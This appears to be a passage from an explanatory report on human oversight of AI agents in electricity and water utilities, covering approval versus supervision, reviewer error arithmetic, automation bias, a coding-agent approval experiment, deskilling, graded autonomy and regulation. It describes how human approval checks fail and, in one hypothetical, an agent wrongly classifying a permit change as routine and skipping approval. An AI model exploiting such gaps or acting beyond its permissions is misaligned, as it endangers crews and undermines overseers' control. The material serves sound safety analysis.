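The formula works only if harm builds up steadily, which is not the case for the most dangerous errors. A false "de-energised" status does no harm until someone touches the line, and then it may kill them. An overdose harms nobody until the water reaches the first customer. For such errors, the company needs a deadline for finding them. In the example of line 14, the agent makes the false entry at 8:40 and the crews set out at 9:30. A program that compares the permit database with the SCADA system every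 15 minutes finds the error by 8:55 at the latest. If it runs once an hour, it may not find the error until 9:40, ten minutes after the crews have left.

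## Human approval, and when an agent may act without it

A person who has to approve an agent's action before it takes effect may catch an error that tests and automatic checks have missed. But approval takes working time, and people tend to get worse at it with repetition. A company therefore has to decide which actions need approval and which the agent may carry out on its own.

### Approving, supervising and reviewing

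If a person must approve each action, the agent can't proceed until they agree. Under supervision, the agent acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. A person who reviews the agent's work afterwards can only correct changes that have already taken effect. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend all three within one workflow: mandatory approval for decisions, live monitoring with the power to interrupt, and later audits with a way to reverse changes.

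Suppose a program carries out a pump command unless an operator objects within ten minutes. This is supervision rather than approval, even if the button is labelled "approve", because the command goes ahead if the operator is away from the screen.

Supervision works only if there is enough time:

time to notice + time to decide + time to intervene < time until harm

If an agent wrongly leaves the reservoir's inlet valve open when the water is at 4.5 metres and rising 2 centimetres a minute, the water reaches the 4.9-metre limit in 20 minutes. The valve takes six minutes to close, so an operator has 14 minutes to notice and decide. The PocketOS deletion took 9 seconds, too fast for anyone watching to stop it. CISA and its partners urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

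Reviewing a sample of writes afterwards is a good way to estimate the error rate, but it can easily miss a particular error. If an agent makes 1,000 writes a day and five are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 41% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁵). That may be enough for meter readings, which the company can correct on the next bill, but it doesn't help with a permit if the crew has already left.

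### What approval needs

Suppose the agent can only draft status changes in the electricity company's permit database, and a permit officer has to approve each one. The agent drafts a change marking line 14 as "de-energised". To judge the change, the officer needs time, independent information, competence and real freedom to refuse.

The officer should have the crew's original message, which reads "ready to switch off", as well as the current and the switch positions from the SCADA system, so that he can check the agent's draft against independent information. If the screen shows only the draft, he cannot check whether it is true.

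He also has to know what the readings mean. A reading of zero amps, for example, doesn't prove that a line is off. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors and their own senses.

An officer's freedom to refuse depends on what happens after a refusal. If approving takes one click, while refusing requires a written reason and leaves a crew of four waiting in a van, the officer has a strong incentive to approve. An hourly target for drafts handled has the same effect. Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system he had little control over. An officer who has 30 seconds to decide and cannot see the SCADA data would be in that position.

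ASD's ACSC and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that has misread "ready to switch off" as "switched off" may also classify the status change as routine and make it without asking for approval.

### The arithmetic of approval

If an agent makes 1,000 proposals a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing them takes 8.3 hours, which is more than a full shift with breaks. If five proposals are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, one wrong action still takes effect every day.

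The reviewer will also refuse some correct proposals. If she wrongly refuses 2% of the 995 correct ones, she will make about 20 mistaken refusals a day, compared with four justified ones. Five out of six of her doubts would be unfounded, which gives her a good reason to stop raising them. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of real positives, and this comparison is also useful for human reviewers.

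The company could instead use the same 8.3 hours to review only the proposals that change a permit status. Suppose there are 50 of these among the 1,000, and they include one of the five errors. The reviewer could then spend ten minutes on each, long enough to look up the switch positions and phone the crew. In the table, this is assumed to raise her success rate to 95%.

| | Review every proposal | Review only permit changes |
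|---|---|---|
| Time per proposal | 30 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Errors caught among those reviewed | 80% | 95% |
| False permit statuses that get through | One every 5 days | One every 20 days |
| Minor errors that get through | 0.8 a day | 4 a day |

Reviewing fewer proposals protects better against the dangerous error but lets through about three more minor errors a day. Even one false permit status every 20 days is far too many if the reviewer is the last safeguard, so the company still needs the automatic comparison with SCADA data. The calculation assumes that the company knows beforehand which 50 proposals are dangerous.

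### How well people review

The 80% in this example may be optimistic because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although the gauges contradicted it. The participants were not trained pilots, but the result shows that displaying correct information is not enough if the person has stopped checking it.

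Recent data on coding agents show a similar pattern. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which the software would never have run.

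Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At a refusal rate of 13.6%, the reviewer in the example above would miss, on average, more than four of the five wrong proposals each day.

The experiment compared the testers with an automatic classifier, which blocked 937 of the commands (89%). The testers caught six (5%) of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so adding a human reviewer after it would have raised the total only from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, which suggests that the commands it missed were also harder for people to catch.

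Anthropic was testing its own feature, and the article does not report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in this experiment. The testers worked in an artificial project where mistakes had no consequences for them, whereas a permit officer knows the crew that a mistake could hurt. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect which testers remained, since people who click quickly get through more requests. The figures are still good evidence that an approval button does not ensure a review, particularly where most requests are harmless, but they are not estimates for a control room.

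In June 2026, almost half of the active users of the agent's command-line version had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A utility that requires too many approvals should expect its staff to look for similar ways around them.

Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presented for approval. This shows that they read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they find more errors in them, because a plan has more in it to disagree with and a user may reject one because he prefers another method. For the agent that plans switching on line 14, an operator could approve all three steps as one plan, which would make a missing step easier to notice than in three separate requests. An automatic check would still have to confirm that each command matches the approved plan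 and that the grid hasn't changed since approval.

With experience, users move from approving each action to supervising the agent. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces an Anthropic study in which interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes the same users as approving more actions automatically while stepping in more often when something looks unusual. More interruptions don't necessarily mean better oversight, because a user who no longer approves each step has to interrupt to correct anything, though this could still be a sensible way to divide attention. Programmers can also usually restore an earlier version of their code, whereas an operator who reopens a breaker can't undo the effects of having closed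 it.

### The loss of skill

A person who supervises an agent has to be able to take over when it fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argues that automation takes away the practice this requires. Designers consider operators unreliable, so they automate the routine work and leave operators the cases that are too hard to automate. Operators then face these cases with less experience than before.

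Bainbridge argues that manual skills decline without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring a machine may be a beginner when he has to act. Knowledge declines too, because people remember how a process behaves by working with it. An operator also needs time to understand the current situation, and she mentions process operators who came to work up to half an hour early to see what the plant was doing. Finally, people are poor at watching for rare events for more than about half an hour, so few can do a job that consists of monitoring.

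Companies may take years to notice a decline in supervisors' skills, because the first supervisors of a new system learned by doing the work themselves. Bainbridge warns that later generations will not have had that chance. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on training.

Evidence from medicine suggests that using AI can weaken people's skills within months. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. When they worked without the AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

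CISA and its partners list skill erosion among the risks of AI in operational technology. The electricity company could reduce this risk by having operators plan one switching job in ten without the agent. An operator who plans 20 jobs a month would then practise on only two, and both may be easy. Simulator sessions with rare faults would maintain skills better, but they would use up some of the time the agent saved.

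### The case for keeping language models out of safety decisions

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners wrote that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology, because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can produce plausible but false information. They also advised limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. In May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its partners went further for agents in general, telling organisations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

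There are reasons for this position besides the unreliability of present models. Testing alone can't practically establish the very low failure rate that a safety decision needs, and engineers can't inspect a language model the way they can inspect an interlock. Human approval doesn't make up for this, since reviewers miss many errors and their skills decline. Conventional protection already exists for most of these decisions, so the company would be replacing a device that has a known failure rate with one that doesn't.

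A fixed boundary also makes it easier to resist gradually expanding what an agent may do without approval. An agent that has drafted permits for a year without a serious error seems ready to issue the simple ones, and then perhaps the others. Each step looks small and the savings are visible immediately, but an error that happens once in ten years may not show up for years. The International Society of Automation (2025) proposes "bright-line criteria" for deciding in advance which uses of AI are acceptable in industrial control systems.

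This position still allows AI to advise people. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning as a source of real-time recommendations for grid operators, and PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) favours AI input with human expertise in the loop. But if operators accept 97% of an AI's recommendations, the AI may in practice be making the decisions.

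### The case for granting autonomy by degrees

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) describe ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts without informing anyone. They recommend choosing the level separately for each function, based first on how it affects the people involved, including their workload and skills, and then on the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They accept high levels of automation for low-risk decisions and for emergencies that leave people no time to respond.

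Requiring approval for every action can make the dangerous ones less safe, which is one of the best arguments for letting agents take some actions without it. A reviewer's attention is limited, so checking a misspelled street name leaves her less time to check a permit. Refusing to let an agent act can also do harm, for example if a leaking main goes unreported overnight because a draft is waiting for a signature. A company also can't learn how an agent performs with real authority without granting it some.

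The power industry has begun work on such a scheme. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* reports that EPRI, the industry's research institute, is developing a framework called SAFERai.power that will include autonomy levels, guardrails and tiers of use. Its founding members include Duke Energy, Pacific Gas & Electric and two of the largest US grid operators, PJM and MISO. Their membership shows an interest in graded assessment but doesn't commit them to letting agents operate equipment. The announcement doesn't include any levels that a utility could apply yet.

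In their May guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend "graduated autonomy", with continuous evaluation to decide when to widen or reduce an agent's authority. They want the agent's design to prevent it from moving on its own from an approved low-risk task to a riskier one. The guidance therefore supports degrees of autonomy, but only within low-risk work. The disagreement is about whether a good enough record could ever justify letting a language model make a safety decision.

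"Demonstrated reliability" is the weakest of the criteria for that purpose, since a good record covers only one version of an agent and may come from easy cases. Reversibility and consequence are stronger because they depend on the action, not the agent, though the company still has to classify each action correctly.

### A record correction

Suppose an agent finds that the maintenance database lists a pump's supplier under an old name and corrects the entry. A mistake in the correction would do little harm, and anyone could reverse it, so both positions allow the agent to act alone, with a review afterwards.

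Other corrections look just as routine, but changing a pump's location from "14 Mill Lane" to "41 Mill Lane" could send a crew to the wrong station, and changing a valve's pressure rating could lead an engineer to choose settings that burst a pipe. The company should therefore set the agent's permissions by field rather than by task. The agent might change supplier names and phone numbers on its own, draft changes to locations for approval, and have no write access to pressure ratings. An engineer has to draw up this list and redo it whenever another program starts to use one of the fields.

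### A voltage adjustment within fixed limits

Suppose an agent chooses the voltage at the substation end of a feeder, and customers must receive between 114 and 126 volts. At peak load the voltage drops by up to 4 volts along the feeder, so the substation has to supply at least 118. Engineers set a permitted range of 118 to 124 volts and allow at most ten changes a day, because each change wears the transformer's mechanism. A conventional controller rejects any command outside those limits.

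With 20 feeders, the agent could make 200 adjustments a day. Approving them at 30 seconds each would take an operator 1 hour and 40 minutes, and he could do little more than compare each setting with limits that the controller already enforces. Supervision suits the task better because the operator can see the voltage on his screen, a poor setting usually causes damage slowly, and he can switch the agent off and return to a fixed value.

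Graded autonomy would let the agent adjust voltages without approval after a trial. CISA and its partners are more cautious in their December guidance. They tell operators to ask first whether an established tool would meet the need, and conventional software has adjusted voltages for decades. Unless the agent clearly does better than that software, the company gains nothing by taking on the extra risk.

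If it does better, there is a good case for letting it act, because the engineers made the safety decision when they set the limits. But those limits can become outdated. If customers at the far end install solar panels, the voltage may rise along the feeder instead of falling. A setting of 124 volts could then give them 127, even though the agent and the controller both kept to the rules. The company needs a voltage meter at the far end and a rule that suspends the agent if the reading leaves the permitted range.

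### Emergency load shedding

When a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. If the frequency falls too far, the generators disconnect to protect themselves, and the whole grid can black out. To prevent this, relays automatically cut off some customers when the frequency drops to a set level. This is called load shedding.

If the frequency starts at 60 hertz and falls by 0.5 hertz a second, relays that act at 59.3 hertz disconnect the first customers after 1.4 seconds. An operator who needs 30 seconds to read a proposal can't approve this action in time. A language-model agent would also be too slow to carry it out, since GridMind took 26 seconds just to summarise a result.

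The relay has cut off customers without human approval for decades, despite the serious consequences. Engineers accept this because the relay follows one rule that they can read and test. The example is therefore a reason not to require human approval for every dangerous action, but it also supports keeping language models out of this one. The need to act faster than people can is a reason to automate the action, but not by itself a reason to use an agent.

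An agent could still help beforehand. It could check customer records against the list of feeders that the relays would disconnect and find, for example, that a dialysis clinic has opened on one of those feeders. An engineer would then have days to check the finding and change the list.

Some emergencies develop more slowly. If a heatwave will leave the grid short of power in 20 minutes, operators choose which areas to disconnect in turn. An agent could propose a plan in under a minute and a power-flow program could check it, leaving the operator perhaps 15 minutes to decide. Approval can work in that time if the operator has practised making such plans himself and would recognise a bad one.

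### What the law requires

None of the security agencies' advice is binding. CISA and its partners state that all actions taken under their document are voluntary, and ASD's ACSC and its partners describe their text as general material, not legal advice. A utility that lets a language model make safety decisions would go against the guidance but might not break any law.

The European Union's AI Act will impose duties on some of these systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

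Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Oversight must match the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, so the article doesn't require approval of every action. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but sets no numerical threshold. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 26 requires a company that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Giving a permit officer a quota and 30 seconds to review each draft would be hard to reconcile with these articles.

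It is less clear which agents count as safety components. The Act's recitals describe components that directly protect infrastructure, people or property, such as systems that monitor water pressure. An agent that enters meter readings clearly doesn't fit that description. One that sets permit statuses could well fit, because a permit exists to protect the crew. The voltage agent is harder to classify if a separate controller enforces the limits.

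In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, which become binding when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. They generally don't cover local distribution, so they probably wouldn't apply to the agent that plans switching for line 14, or to anything at a water company. NERC requires certified operators in the real-time control positions for the high-voltage grid. An agent can't hold that certificate, but the requirement leaves open how much a certified operator may delegate to an agent.

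NERC's cybersecurity standards, known as CIP, apply to the computers an agent runs on or connects to if those computers belong to a covered system. In March 2026, FERC approved 11 updated CIP standards that allow utilities to use virtual machines (FERC, 2026). It also approved new password and intrusion-detection requirements for lower-impact systems, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*. These rules help control who can reach an agent but don't limit what it may decide.

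They can also miss a change in the agent itself. CIP-010 requires utilities to record a baseline of each covered system's software and settings and to manage changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a supplier's model update can change how an AI tool behaves without altering that baseline. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the update changes nothing on the utility's own computers. HSI's *AI in the Control Room* adds that the CIP standards were not written for AI that learns or is updated often. Both companies sell services to utilities, but the gap follows from what the baseline contains.

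The newest American proposals with "AI" in the headlines address the risks that large computing sites pose to the grid, not the actions of AI agents. In July 2026, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file standards for these risks by 31 December. The drafts cover sites of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above, and as of mid-October they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They treat data centres as large electricity customers and would apply equally to sites that mine cryptocurrency.
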